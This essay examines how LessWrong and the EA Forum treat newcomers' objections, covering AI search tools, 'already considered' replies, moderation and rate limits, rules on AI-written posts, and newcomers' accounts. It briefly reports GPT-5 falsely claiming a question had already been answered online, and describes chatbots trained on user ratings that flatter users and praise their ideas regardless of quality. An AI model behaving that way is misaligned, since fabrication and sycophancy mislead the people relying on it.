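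AI search tools could cut a newcomer's hour of searching to a few minutes. They would mainly help by finding matches that ordinary keyword search misses because the wording differs. In a discussion of duplicated ideas, one LessWrong member wrote that people often describe essentially the same idea in completely different terms. The same member thought that language models already gave decent answers when asked which LessWrong posts cover an idea, and that anybody who wrote up an idea before running several such queries was wasting their time.

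*I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a tool that searches 36,220 posts and 289,721 comments from the site, along with tens of thousands of newsletter posts. It compares texts by meaning, so it can match those on the same subject even if they share few words. The public version requires the address of an existing post and returns the 100 most similar documents, so it doesn't help somebody who has only a question. It also leaves out anything with less than 5 karma, which may well exclude earlier newcomers' versions of the same objection and the replies they received.

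Another tool, Scry, lets a user's AI agent run its own searches. *Show LW* describes its launch, when it covered LessWrong, research papers and several other sources. By September 2026, it held 500 terabytes of material from across the internet, according to *Show EA* (2026). The question-and-answer site that Miles started has a chatbot that searches a curated set of AI safety texts and links to the ones it used. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises readers to check the sources.

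Nobody seems to have tested how often any of these tools finds the earlier discussion of an alignment argument. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where people have used AI to search for existing solutions to the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions posed by Paul Erdős and listed on a website. The site marks each problem as open or solved, but "open" often means only that somebody looked for an existing solution and didn't find one.

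In a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke described asking OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for published solutions to every problem marked open on the Erdős Problems site. It found solutions to ten. One was in a paper that proved a more general result in different vocabulary and mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem. Another was in a brief remark between two theorems. A published review of the paper had overlooked the remark, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier article in German. Sawhney and Sellke did not see GPT-5 invent any references during this search. Elsewhere in the collection, however, two computer scientists asked GPT-5 an unsolved question about codes, and it falsely claimed both that one of them had already asked it on a public website and that it had been answered there.

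Successes like these don't settle what a newcomer should conclude when the AI finds nothing. Mathematicians now post failed AI searches on the Erdős site as a "soft certificate" that a solution probably isn't in print, but earlier solutions sometimes turn up later. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) summarises a community register of AI work on the problems. The register lists about 60 results that AI produced with little human help and that have no known comparable precedent, and about 25 whose precedents were found only afterwards. So roughly three in ten results that had looked new turned out to have a precedent, and the true share may be higher. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of the problems that AI solved had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's mathematical olympiad team.

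People still do some of this checking. When an AI solved another Erdős problem, #728, a forum member with a strong record of finding earlier solutions searched for one and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that nobody can rule one out.

Tests on broader literature searches have given less encouraging results. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave the topics of 72 expert-written surveys of language model research to seven "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a report. The best agent found 20.92% of the papers the surveys cited. Three newer agents reached at most 25.14%. These scores probably understate the agents' usefulness because, as *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues, experts often cite papers for reasons unrelated to the topic. A newcomer also needs only one good text. If an agent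 has a 25% chance of finding any given text, and five texts independently make the same point, it has about a 76% chance of finding at least one. If only one text makes the point, the chance stays at 25%. On these assumptions, AI search works best for objections that newcomers often raise, which regulars can also answer most easily, and worst for rare ones.

A newcomer might skip the sources and ask an AI whether an idea is new. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ideas from machine learning conference submissions whose human reviewers agreed about originality, plus weaker ideas generated by an AI. Deleting one sentence about reviewers from the instructions changed which idea one model chose as newer in 55.8% of pairs, even though the pairs stayed the same. Supplying related papers helped only a little and sometimes made the results worse.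 One model correctly labelled an idea combining two concepts as new, but after it was given papers on each concept separately, it called the idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients". A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had unlimited web search and still scored only 0.78 out of 1, no better than older models given five short abstracts.

Models have improved since then, and alignment objections differ from conference papers. But regulars make the same mistake as in that case when they take a new objection for a similar old one, so a newcomer shouldn't treat an AI's "people have discussed this" as more reliable than a regular's. If the AI gives a link, the newcomer can check whether the text answers their objection.

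### Who searches now

An AI search takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of the forum's vocabulary, so regulars can more fairly expect newcomers to try one first. AI search also makes it easier for regulars to find links. In the basic example, suppose it cuts the time a link would save each reader who searches from an hour to 10 minutes, and that half the readers now search instead of a fifth. The readers' total loss falls from 120 minutes to 50. But if the regular can find the link in 1 minute instead of 5, it is worth finding unless their time is worth more than 50 times a reader's, up from 24 times. The regular also knows which discussion they had in mind, so they can pick it out of search results much faster than a newcomer can.

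Searching before posting also has drawbacks. A LessWrong member who used to research thoroughly first said they often lost interest before writing anything, so nobody found out whether the idea was any good. Reading other people's versions could also displace whatever was unusual in their own. And because they spent years reading without posting, it was harder for others to correct their misconceptions. Another member doubted that publishing a thought without checking what others had written showed serious engagement. Both agreed that tools should do most of the sorting, because people with deep knowledge have little time to help others read.

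AI has meanwhile given regulars more to read. In the EA Forum post *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader complained of 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by new accounts, many of them long and apparently written entirely by AI. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but could no longer pick them out. A commenter explained that a post used to take much longer to write than to read, so its existence showed that the writer had made some effort. This is no longer true of AI-written posts, and reading them "consumes time asymmetrically".

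Others defended AI-assisted writing. One member, who worked more than 60 hours a week, said they often had to either develop an idea with a chatbot or not post it at all. The head of the team that runs the forum mentioned two people who had spoken their detailed thoughts to an AI and got a good post out of it, and added that the site already labels posts that its detection software identifies as AI-written. Another commenter suggested that readers use AI to screen new posts. AI systems would then filter which objections regulars see. LessWrong lets writers put AI-generated text in collapsible sections, so readers can skip it.

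Linking to the original argument takes longer when a post is long and AI-written, because a regular first has to work out what its objection is. If that takes 15 minutes and finding the link takes another 5, c is 20. A post with a single upvote may have no other readers, which would make n 1. If the newcomer has a one-in-five chance of spending an hour searching without the link, the link saves an average of 12 minutes, so the regular should find it only if their time is worth less than 0.6 times the newcomer's. The regular will probably skip the post instead. They may also skip a post by a newcomer who searched carefully, found nothing and wrote every word themselves, because it looks much the same in a list of titles.

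## How moderation rules adopted the reply

By April 2023, LessWrong's moderators were getting more posts about AI from newcomers than they could answer. Many people had come to the site because of a recent TIME article in which Yudkowsky argued for shutting down the development of advanced AI. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* (2023), a moderator wrote that recent arrivals seemed to want to discuss AI and had no particular commitment to the site's standards of argument. Moderators had often published weak submissions and let readers vote them down. Now they began to stop more of them before publication, and one thing they checked was whether the writer knew what the forum had already discussed.

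### The April 2023 policy

The moderator explained that LessWrong treats some questions as more settled than the rest of the internet does, so that members can move on to harder ones. They compared the site to a university, which has room for undergraduates as well as researchers but doesn't admit everyone.

University applicants can look up the entry requirements, though, and LessWrong's were hard to find. Staff often felt that a comment was missing something elementary, but "'the basics' aren't well indexed and easy to reference". In the meantime, the moderator expected participants to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences, and advised downvoted newcomers who hadn't read them to start with the highlights. Like a regular who remembers an argument but can't find it, the staff fell back on a reading list.

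In the comments, a moderator posted a quick draft of an FAQ for people whose submissions the staff turned down. The first common reason it listed was that a submission "fails to acknowledge or build upon standard responses and objections". The moderator conceded that newcomers had understandably missed a lot because the core readings were long. But interest in the site was growing, and the staff didn't want new work to be buried under posts from people who hadn't caught up. The other reasons were poor reasoning, unclear writing, too little substance and rudeness.

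The first reason doesn't depend on the objection being wrong. Another draft in the same comments listed common failures in posts about AI. One was proposing that an AI should do something that sounds helpful without describing how to make it do so. The moderator answered that nobody knows how to point an AI at a goal, and that a simple English sentence hides many assumptions. They added that two people in the field had disagreed about something related, so the matter might not be completely settled, but they still thought the typical newcomer who made this proposal was saying nothing useful that others hadn't already said. The draft gave a similar answer to people who arrived to call the site a doomsday cult. The moderator thought this was a fairly reasonable first impression and would have been interested to hear it from the first person to say it, but wrote that "you're not saying anything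 new by bringing it up".

A forum can reject repeated arguments without judging whether they are right, as academic journals do. But this rule also lets moderators reject old objections whose standard answers are weak. Five of the 100 objections in the invented example were of this kind, and a moderator who rejected all five as repeats would be applying the rule correctly.

Writers can avoid rejection by showing that they know the standard answer and explaining what is wrong with it. The FAQ draft recommended criticising the reasons behind a common view as well as the view itself, and said the staff tried hard not to reject things merely because they disagreed. However, newcomers can only address the standard answer if they can find it, which the staff had just said was hard. The moderators were also uneasy about the policy. In the policy post, one wrote that "there's something sketchy about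 rejecting criticism" and mentioned the danger of groupthink.

### What happens to a first post

Within about a month, the staff had built a review process that is still broadly in use. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), a member of staff reviews each new user's first post or comment before it appears. In March 2026, this review still covered everyone who had never posted or commented, and a smaller number of people who had. The moderator either publishes the submission or selects one or more standard reasons for rejecting it, and the site sends the writer a paragraph on each reason. Moderators often add a message of their own, or send one instead.

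Two of the standard paragraphs are "already considered" replies. Under the heading "Not addressing relevant prior discussion", moderators tell writers that they have overlooked earlier discussion "that much of the LessWrong audience is already familiar with", but the standard text can't identify that discussion. A writer who doesn't know where it is can search the site, look through its index of concepts, or ask in an open thread, where whoever answers has to find it for them.

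The other paragraph had the heading "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" (American universities usually number introductory courses 101). Moderators have since changed the heading to "Insufficient Quality for AI Content".

| Notice | Where it sends the writer | Closest form of the reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Not addressing relevant prior discussion" | Site search, the index of concepts, or an open thread | Unnamed |
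| "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content" | A page of introductory material on AI and, in a later version, a thread for questions about AI | Reading-list |
| "Insufficient Quality for AI Content" | The same introductory page, with advice to try again with one short, strong argument | Reading-list |
| A moderator's own message | Wherever the moderator chooses | Linked, if it gives the text |

The new heading is politer but less informative, since "101-Level" at least showed writers that their point was elementary. Under both headings, moderators say they look for good reasoning, a new and interesting point, new evidence or work that builds on earlier discussion, so a writer can't tell which one was missing. Some notices state only that the bar for new users is particularly high and that the submission didn't quite meet it.

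The staff use standard paragraphs because they have little time. In 2023, a moderator described the team as checking about 20 posts and comments a day from newish users and spending about 20 minutes a day on new and downvoted users. That is about a minute each, enough to read about 250 words. Obvious cases presumably take a few seconds, which leaves longer for the others, but not enough to read a 2,000-word essay properly, let alone compare it with old discussions to see whether its objection is new. This helps explain why the staff want newcomers to state their main point in about three sentences at the start. They also advise against fiction and long manifestos as a first post, because these are hard to evaluate quickly.

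Rejected submissions go into a public log, usually with the reasons. The staff built the log so that people could look for good posts rejected by mistake or check whether the staff's decisions were fair. Writers who disagree with a decision can message the staff, raise it in an open thread or write a post about moderation, although a newcomer's post would presumably have to get past the same reviewers. According to the FAQ draft, the staff might not answer messages and couldn't engage in long exchanges.

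Outside readers can use the log to count wrongful dismissals, which they can't do when a regular simply tells somebody that their point is old. They could take a hundred posts rejected for ignoring earlier discussion, look for that discussion and see how often it answers the post. Nobody seems to have published such a check. One member who browsed the log when it opened reported that it made their eyes hurt and increased their respect for the moderators. The same member thought that an occasional beginner's question was useful because it gave people a chance to rethink the basics and perhaps update an FAQ, but that if there were too many, they would go unanswered or be answered only by other beginners.

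The staff argued that newcomers should find the new process less frightening than the old one, since quick feedback from a moderator is better than downvotes from many people. Whether or not newcomers agree, only people who read the log can challenge a rejection, while any passing reader can answer an "already considered" reply in a public thread by pointing out that the objection is different from the old one or that the old answer was poor.

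### Rate limits

Newcomers who get past review face limits on how much they can write. In a comment under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator proposed that all users start with one comment a day and one post a week. The staff settled on looser limits, and in January 2025 users with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. Users whose total karma had fallen to −1 or lower could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks, and comments under their own posts counted towards the limit.

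Suppose a newcomer's first post ends up at −3, and five people reply that the forum has already dealt with its argument, each citing a different discussion. The newcomer would need five days to answer them separately, or would have to answer them all in one comment. By the fifth day, most readers would probably have moved on.

The moderator who designed the limits wrote that downvoted material from new users tends to be badly argued, hard to read, rude or a rehash of topics that LessWrong has discussed at length. Votes don't show which of these reasons the voters had in mind, so a newcomer with an unpopular but new objection gets the same limit as a newcomer who is rude. The moderator admitted that the rule would occasionally be unfair to people posting in good faith, and compared it to a spam filter that lets them try again the next day.

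Members also complained that one strong downvote from the person they were arguing with could be enough to restrict them. The staff had tried to prevent this by requiring several different downvoters for the harsher limits. The moderator agreed that this requirement worked badly, because anyone who comments a lot collects a few downvoters. The staff later applied the escalating limits only to users with negative karma. The EA Forum has adopted the same automatic limits.

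### Machine-written submissions

In July 2025, LessWrong moderator Raemon reported a new kind of submission in *Raemon's Shortform*, estimating that 10 to 20 new users a day were writing posts about an "emergent" process they had discovered while talking to a chatbot, usually in prose that looked AI-generated. A member then spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this sort of thing, and all of them suggested LessWrong.

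A colleague's table showed that the estimate was too high. The average in the previous month was about eight a day, up from less than one, plus about 80 comments in total. This puzzled Raemon, because the staff had about 30 new users to process most mornings, sometimes 60, and seemed to reject more than half, probably more than three-quarters, for careless AI-written text. The difference may be partly because moderators put the job off and submissions piled up. For scale, a user counted 507 published posts in February 2026. LessWrong doesn't seem to have published figures on how many rejections are for ignoring earlier discussion.

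Raemon also wished for one standard post that would talk these newcomers out of their belief, and a member wrote *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025) in response. The member explained that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so the chatbots become very good at inferring what a user wants to hear. Users who ask leading questions about whether the AI is conscious get spiritual answers, and users who hope to solve alignment get an enthusiastic research assistant that praises their ideas regardless of quality. The post gave moderators a specific text to link to, which they didn't have for most rejected posts.

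The member avoided telling rejected writers that their ideas were wrong. A paper written with an AI reads the same whether the idea behind it is valuable or worthless, and experienced readers who have been through dozens of worthless ones stop reading when they recognise the style. They follow the same rule as Alexander's security guard, for the same reason. The member advised writers to start again without AI help and to try the idea out on other people in a few sentences, and said that writers with poor English would do better to submit their own wording than to let a chatbot polish it.

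By early 2026, Raemon was seeing fewer posts of this kind and more that looked like real research. The typical writer said they were not an expert but had spent months running machine learning experiments with ChatGPT. The posts sounded plausible but didn't explain why the experiments would be interesting, and the moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was genuine. One member said LessWrong had in effect published students' work below its usual standard because students learn from the feedback. The member expected AI-written posts to reach the same level soon and drown out the students, without anybody learning from the feedback. The member proposed a much higher bar for the main site and a separate channel with lower standards for students.

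### Rules on AI-written text

LessWrong's March 2025 policy let people use AI as a writing assistant if they added a lot of value, vouched for every claim, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), the style condition made the policy "a de-facto ban", which the staff enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

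Since March 2026, writers have had to put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited in labelled blocks. They can still use AI for research and light editing. Detection software scores each post, and the site automatically rejects any that score above a threshold, including posts by established users. The staff lowered this threshold when they introduced the labelling rule. They thought it "pretty unlikely" that they would approve a new user's post made up mainly of labelled AI text. A stricter note that the staff have added to the 2025 policy forbids first-time writers to use any AI-generated text.

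The staff's main argument is that readers treat a person's words as testimony about what that person thinks. A writer who is asked why they are so confident about a claim can't usefully answer that a chatbot wrote the sentence and they aren't confident after all. Another moderator cared more that publishing a sentence implies it is worth reading, when an AI can produce thousands of sentences that nobody has judged to be worth reading.

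Some users with good reputations objected. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of AI models, dictates a draft, has an AI turn it into prose in his style and then edits the result. He thought the rule would have forced him to label several of his most popular posts as AI-written. Moderators checked the ones he linked to, found that the detector scored them all at zero, and told him they were fine. They also offered to consider exceptions for people who messaged them before publishing. One moderator explained that they didn't trust people to judge how much of a text was their own, especially the new users who arrive every day, although established users often got it wrong too. A newcomer whose own writing sets off the detector can also message the staff, but first has to convince them that a person wrote it.

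Another objection was that style and quality aren't the same thing. One user complained that an outsider who did good alignment research with AI would also have to persuade people to read it despite the label. A moderator asked the user to look at the list of rejected posts and say whether letting unmarked AI text in would improve the site. The user searched the list and found that moderators had made about a dozen rejections by hand under the policy in six months, while software had made the vast majority. In the discussion on Raemon's page, another member had argued that a filter for AI text measured the wrong thing, using a comment that an AI had helped to write as an example. The member then reread the comment critically, found it much worse than it had first seemed, and decided that heavy AI use was an adequate sign of low quality for now.

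A rejection for AI writing differs from an "already considered" reply because it doesn't imply that the idea is old or wrong. But it can affect a good objection in the same way. A newcomer who makes a new point in a chatbot's prose is turned away, possibly by software, before anyone has looked at the point.

The EA Forum has handled the same problem mostly through labels. Its moderators first asked authors to disclose AI writing at the top of their posts. People who had used AI only for research added needless warnings, while some who posted low-effort AI writing claimed to have edited it thoroughly. So since July 2026 the site has used a detector's score to label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators rejected a ban because some writers find AI very helpful for getting their ideas across. They also decided against leaving everything to votes, because readers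 waste time on posts that look good but turn out to contain almost nothing.

Some members there thought that votes would be enough, since a post with little karma gets little attention anyway. Others, including the daily reader who could no longer pick out the real newcomers, wanted AI-written posts deleted. One member cared about quality but also wanted to know that they were talking to a person, and thought that readers couldn't tell this from how good an argument was. Under the EA Forum's rules, an objection in AI-written prose at least gets published, though with a label that will make some people skip it.

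### The Alignment Forum's closed membership

The Alignment Forum had restricted who could post well before these changes. Peter Hase (2021), in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, described trying to join it. Hase was a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of how machine learning models arrive at their outputs. He applied twice through the website in 2020, adding details of his research the second time, and heard nothing. Owen Shen, a member who was writing a long review of interpretability papers with him, then contacted a moderator, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong, from which staff could promote it to the Alignment Forum. Hase applied a third time and again got no reply. A week before publication, he learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators promoted them.

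In April 2021 Shen used his own account to publish the review, which summarised 70 papers. Hase couldn't reply to comments on the Alignment Forum or correct the text himself. Afterwards Hase asked, through Shen, whether the review had changed anything, and a moderator said they would not promote him. Nobody on the staff was responsible for promotions.

An administrator apologised and said the form was never meant to work as an application. Staff used it as information when deciding whom to invite. Members could promote other people's posts and comments to the Alignment Forum, so being a member was more like being a curator than an author. The administrator also said that when the team was setting up the site, researchers had almost unanimously said they wouldn't take part in an open forum because the quality of open forums was so low. For those researchers, closed membership was nearly the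 forum's whole purpose. Outsiders could comment on the LessWrong copy of any post, and staff would usually promote relevant, high-quality comments within a day. Hase's inability to reply as a co-author was a bug, which the administrator promised to fix.

The administrator compared the arrangement favourably with academic fields, most of which hold their discussions where the public can't see them. Hase answered that anybody can submit a paper to a conference and take part if it is accepted. He thought he had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get his post onto the Alignment Forum. His main complaint was that an outsider could only post on LessWrong and wait, with no way to ask for a post to be promoted or learn why it hadn't been. He suggested a separate channel on the Alignment Forum for new posters, with existing members sorting their contributions.

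No moderator had told Hase that his ideas were old, so this refusal differs from the "already considered" reply. But the staff's reasons were similar to those regulars give for not answering newcomers. The staff had too little time to run a trial system, and the researchers they most wanted to keep would leave if they had to wade through weak comments. Hase's account is one person's experience from more than five years ago, and the staff may have improved the process since.

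The administrator had considered and rejected a queue in which staff would review submissions before publication. Queues take a lot of work, and authors get no replies or votes while they wait, sometimes for days. On LessWrong, an outsider could comment and get an answer immediately. Two years later, LessWrong introduced a queue for new users' first submissions. A researcher with no account who wants to answer an Alignment Forum post now has to wait for a moderator to approve the comment, and then for a moderator or member to promote it.

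## What newcomers report about discouragement and leaving

Most of the evidence on how "already considered" replies affect newcomers comes from newcomers who described their experience on the same forums. Few of their accounts are about these replies, and more are about rejected submissions, unexplained downvotes or harsh comments. Some writers experienced several of these at once. Other members usually answered, often with a different explanation of what had gone wrong.

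### "We've heard this before"

One LessWrong newcomer posted long essays arguing that AI will wipe out humanity because competition will push companies and countries to abandon alignment. After a poor reception, they announced in a post that they were leaving. In the comments, they complained that people "just say 'we've heard this before' and fail to cite anything", and said this had happened more times than they could count. This is a direct report of "already considered" replies that name no source, although the frequency is self-reported.

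One member then linked to an earlier post and quoted a 2011 text on how an arms race could lead AI developers to neglect safety. The newcomer called this the best reply they had received and the first to point to a source. Another member linked to a well-known essay by Scott Alexander on how competition drives people towards outcomes that none of them want. The newcomer thought this was another vague dismissal, because Alexander had not concluded that alignment was impossible.

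Each time, the newcomer replied that earlier writers had said competition makes alignment harder, while the newcomer's essays said it makes alignment impossible. One member did address the stronger claim, objecting that the essays showed that each step towards extinction could happen, not that it would. The newcomer answered that, given enough time, "could" turns into "will". This is true only if the yearly risk doesn't fall quickly. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of disaster within 300 years is about 95%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance never gets above about 18%. Someone who had sent a link about arms races could have added a sentence on this point, which the newcomer considered the new part of the argument.

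Several members agreed with much of the newcomer's argument, so "we've heard this before" didn't mean the newcomer was wrong. One member compared the newcomer to an amateur astronomer who brings blurry photographs of an asteroid to a conference of people already working on deflecting it.

Members also attributed the downvotes to the essays' great length and the newcomer's use of AI to edit them. Another member guessed that readers had seen the word "capitalism", taken the essays for politics, which the site discourages, and voted without considering whether it was good to drive the writer away. This member didn't endorse the downvotes and thought the essays looked coherent and probably correct. But they hadn't read the essays properly either, because they expected to agree and nobody had given them a reason to spend the time. The newcomer replied that this was exactly their complaint.

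A link can also come across as a dismissal. In *Visionary arrogance and a criticism of LessWrong voting* (2025), a LessWrong user proposed requiring people who downvote a post to give a reason. An early commenter linked to a very similar discussion from several months before, saying the user might be interested in it. The user asked whether this meant that the post deserved downvotes for repeating an old point, and downvoted the comment. The commenter explained that they hadn't meant this, and the user reversed the votes.

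Later in the thread, the user suggested that downvoters could leave a short tip such as "Same ideas posted recently", with a link. The commenter had done nearly that. The post was already at −3 when the comment arrived, so the user read the link as an explanation of the downvotes. If the score had been above zero, they might well have taken it as a reading suggestion.

### Required reading

Most complaints about reading-list replies date from LessWrong's early years, and they tend to be about the general expectation that newcomers read the Sequences, not about a reply to a particular objection. One newcomer scoffed at a page listing what people should study, and in places memorise, before starting the Sequences, saying it reminded them of a child reciting lessons in front of a class. They thought a list of useful resources would help, but that it was condescending to set adults homework before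 they could post on an internet forum. The person who wrote the page thanked them and changed the wording.

Another newcomer had seen people lose karma for not knowing enough about AI and other favourite subjects, and thought that reading the Sequences was a huge amount to ask of someone who had just joined. They also noticed the wrongful dismissal described earlier, in which regulars who were tired of hearing the same mistakes would skim an unusual point and take it for a common one. The newcomer admitted making the same error when reading other people's posts. They asked for a page on the ten main ways in which new and old users annoy each other, and five to ten short articles on the site's core subjects.

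A regular offered a list of fifty essays instead, saying that the site's core writing was longer than *The Lord of the Rings* and anyone who wanted to get seriously involved would have to do a lot of background reading. Another regular offered to look at any new FAQ entries the newcomer wrote. The newcomer counted the site's bluntness among their top five reasons for joining, so their complaint was about not knowing the expectations in advance.

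The 2012 thread about a stricter LessWrong includes similar testimony. A member who had more than 1,000 karma but was still partway through the Sequences recalled that fear of downvotes had been the biggest barrier to saying hello, and wondered whether people in their position counted as noise. Another had read the site for over a year but had begun posting only a month before, in threads about fan fiction. A handful of the essays seemed to be changing their life, but they gave up on others that bored them, because they visited for leisure. They called themselves part of the community's doom and offered their sympathy.

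Some regulars thought the reading was what made people good contributors. During a later redesign of the site, someone involved reported interviews with several strong contributors from earlier years. Most had spent months reading, including the Sequences, before they wrote anything, and the interviewer concluded that reading the Sequences from front to back helps people a lot. That may be true, but the interviews covered only people who had stayed and done well, so they left out anyone who read for months and then gave up.

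### A rejected submission

Another newcomer submitted a proposal for measuring how well an AI is aligned to LessWrong. By their account, the first feedback was that the post was too simple, so they added detail, and the next was that it was too complex, so they cut it back. A moderator then mentioned an "overall policy of not reading it in enough detail to make the call" and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The newcomer emailed the team, got no answer, tried posting in an open thread and was banned.

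The newcomer described this on the EA Forum as an example of gatekeeping and asked how many others LessWrong had rejected in the same way. A reader there looked at the rejected post and said its thoughts were scattered and very hard to follow, which made it hard to give feedback. The newcomer thanked the reader for "honest, genuine feedback" and agreed that the paragraphs could have been in a better order. They had written that they might be totally wrong or even delusional and, if so, wanted to be told in terms they could understand.

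This account doesn't concern the "already considered" reply, because nobody told the newcomer that the idea was old. It does show that a newcomer may accept plain criticism of their writing more readily than a refusal without clear reasons. In the moderators' defense, the newcomer says one of them discussed the post in private messages, which must have taken far longer than the minute or so that staff could spend on a typical submission.

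### Downvotes without comment

The user who proposed compulsory reasons for downvotes complained that they sometimes spent hours on a post and got only a couple of downvotes, which gave them no idea how to improve it. They also thought that a post with a negative score was much less visible to other readers. Within about a day, 12 votes had brought the proposal's score to −17.

A commenter who was "feeling generous today" explained that good logic alone doesn't entitle writers to attention, and that people downvote for many reasons, including that a post seems elementary or ignores previous work. The commenter had also needed to read the proposal twice, because it explained how to carry out its recommendation before stating it. The user accepted this and moved the recommendation to the top. Another commenter compared posts to food on a market stall, where buyers don't care whether the cook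 took seven hours or seven minutes. The user answered that they weren't asking anyone to buy their sandwiches, only asking people not to tell the whole market that the sandwiches were bad without saying why.

On the EA Forum, someone interested in AI safety described a similar introduction to the site. They had argued that unsafe AI is already here, because AI systems learn from the records of a human culture shaped by domination. Readers downvoted the post within hours and nobody commented. The writer also had to wait five days between posts because of negative karma. They attributed the karma mostly to one comment about the irony of debating AI rights while people still contest basic human rights. They acknowledged that their argument might be baseless, but thought it more likely that the forum didn't welcome dissent.

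One reply pointed out that every intellectual community takes some claims for granted, considers others probably mistaken but worth discussing, and dismisses the rest as too misguided to discuss. Biologists, for example, mostly don't engage with religious alternatives to evolution. A forum that ignores some claims therefore doesn't necessarily ignore all dissent. People seldom think their own contributions are too misguided to discuss, so being ignored feels much the same whether the reasons are good or bad. The feeling is poor evidence of unfairness, but that doesn't show that readers treated this writer fairly. The person replying found the question of what better evidence would look like interesting and difficult.

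A LessWrong user counted 48 posts under the site's tag for AI safety materials. Two of them were by accounts that the site marks as new. Both were the writers' first posts, and they were the only posts with scores below zero, at −8 and −12. The user had written the first of these two. If a writer's newness had no connection with scores, directly or through the quality of the posts, the odds against the two new accounts having the two lowest scores would be 1,127 to 1.

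Newcomers' posts may score low because first posts are probably weaker on average. One member thought neither post was very good, and had not read or voted on the one at −12 because it had no paragraph breaks and did not clearly state its conclusion at the top. They added that a great deal of introductory material on alignment already existed. The user answered that the existing arguments still failed to convince large parts of the population. The two agreed that a score between 0 and 5 would have been fairer. Another member preferred that new people think concretely about the problem before working on public materials, but wanted their first experience to be good and was considering writing guidance for them.

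The count also has a weakness that nobody in the discussion raised. A new account presumably loses the mark eventually if its first post does well and its owner stays, so some of the other 46 posts may have been successful first posts by people who no longer looked new. The user also probably examined this tag because their own post was under it, so other tags might not show the pattern.

A LessWrong moderator wrote some years ago that newcomers were downvoted too rarely for this to be a great worry, and that staff saw every comment with a score of one or lower. The complaint staff heard most was about overly critical comments. But a member with more than 4,000 karma, who knew many regulars personally, wrote that they still could not always tell why readers had downvoted a post, and that it must be much worse for newcomers.

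### Harsh criticism

The newcomers quoted so far mostly wanted more response, while established writers more often complain of too much. Sabien's essay *Killing Socrates* argues that a forum can lose its best writers to people who criticise constantly and build nothing. Asking a writer to define every word takes the critic almost no effort, but answering takes the writer a lot, and readers may take a refusal to answer as a sign that the writer has no answer. As writers leave, the proportion of critics rises, which makes writing less rewarding for those who remain. Newcomers then copy the critics, assuming that this is how the forum works.

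An anonymous EA Forum member of more than seven years, who had mostly stopped posting on both forums for the reasons Sabien gave, reposted the essay there. They guessed that for every well-known person who leaves for these reasons, tens to more than 100 others leave without saying anything. Neither the guess nor the essay is specifically about newcomers.

Sabien's argument does bear on the "already considered" reply, though, because the reply saves regulars from the long exchanges that wear them down. The moderator who worried little about downvotes did worry about regulars wearing out, and thought LessWrong had declined in its early years largely because experienced users drifted away. A forum that asked regulars to argue with every newcomer might therefore keep more newcomers but lose more regulars.

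### Why people hesitate to write on the EA Forum

In March 2024, Pinsent, an EA Forum member, asked readers what stopped them from posting and invited them to answer in public or through an anonymous form (*Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?*, 2024). Four days later, the form had received 20 responses, all of which gave a reason for being reluctant or unable to write. *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* (2024) sorts these reasons and links to the full answers so that readers can check the sorting.

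Pinsent put people who were too busy in a separate category from those who found that writing for the forum took too long, because the second reason implied that the forum's standards were very high. Only a minority suggested an improvement. One respondent wanted everybody's vote to carry equal weight, which they thought would reduce groupthink and get them to write "often and happily, instead of seldom and begrudgingly". Other ideas included small cash prizes, anonymous discussions, and a label showing how much of an article a commenter had read.

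Two of the public answers described something close to the "already considered" reply. One member thought that people on the forum had "a tendency to assume that all good ideas have already been explored", especially when an idea sounded familiar. Another wanted each of their posts to add something significantly new, but assumed by default that others had probably covered any idea that was new to them, and checking would take time. In effect, this person gave themselves the reply without identifying any earlier work.

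In an earlier EA Forum discussion of the same question, a long-standing member with a draft that was probably over a year old described a similar experience. They said that whenever they found a topic they wanted to write about, they discovered a good post they agreed with that already made the point. A co-writer of the post that started the discussion replied that repetition can be useful because new readers see the idea and the writer learns by writing. Another commenter doubted that the forum gained much from repeated, very similar posts. The member with the old draft had found the earlier posts and could judge them, but someone who only assumes that an earlier post exists may drop a new idea.

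The other public answers to Pinsent were mostly about how readers would react. One person wrote that readers often downvoted unconventional or unpolished posts very early and without explanation, after which few people saw them. Another found posting stressful every time and wasted hours checking for comments and changes in karma. Their drafts stayed unfinished because heading off every exception and rebuttal would have taken ten times the effort. A third described two groups, beginners who fear ridicule and senior people who don't have time to write to the forum's standard and then deal with long, eloquent but mistaken comments.

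The forum's content manager, who had joined the team four months earlier, had expected to see people tearing ideas apart, but found that readers usually downvoted a poor post quietly and sometimes gave its writer very helpful comments. A member was not sure that quiet downvotes were better, since newer users are the least likely to guess the reason for them. A developer on the team thought it wrong to assure people that nobody would criticise them, because somebody probably would, and more honest to tell them that posting is brave and can bring benefits, including jobs. When Pinsent's results came out, a commenter defended the high bar as a way to keep discussion among well-informed people, but wondered whether it left the forum vulnerable to groupthink.

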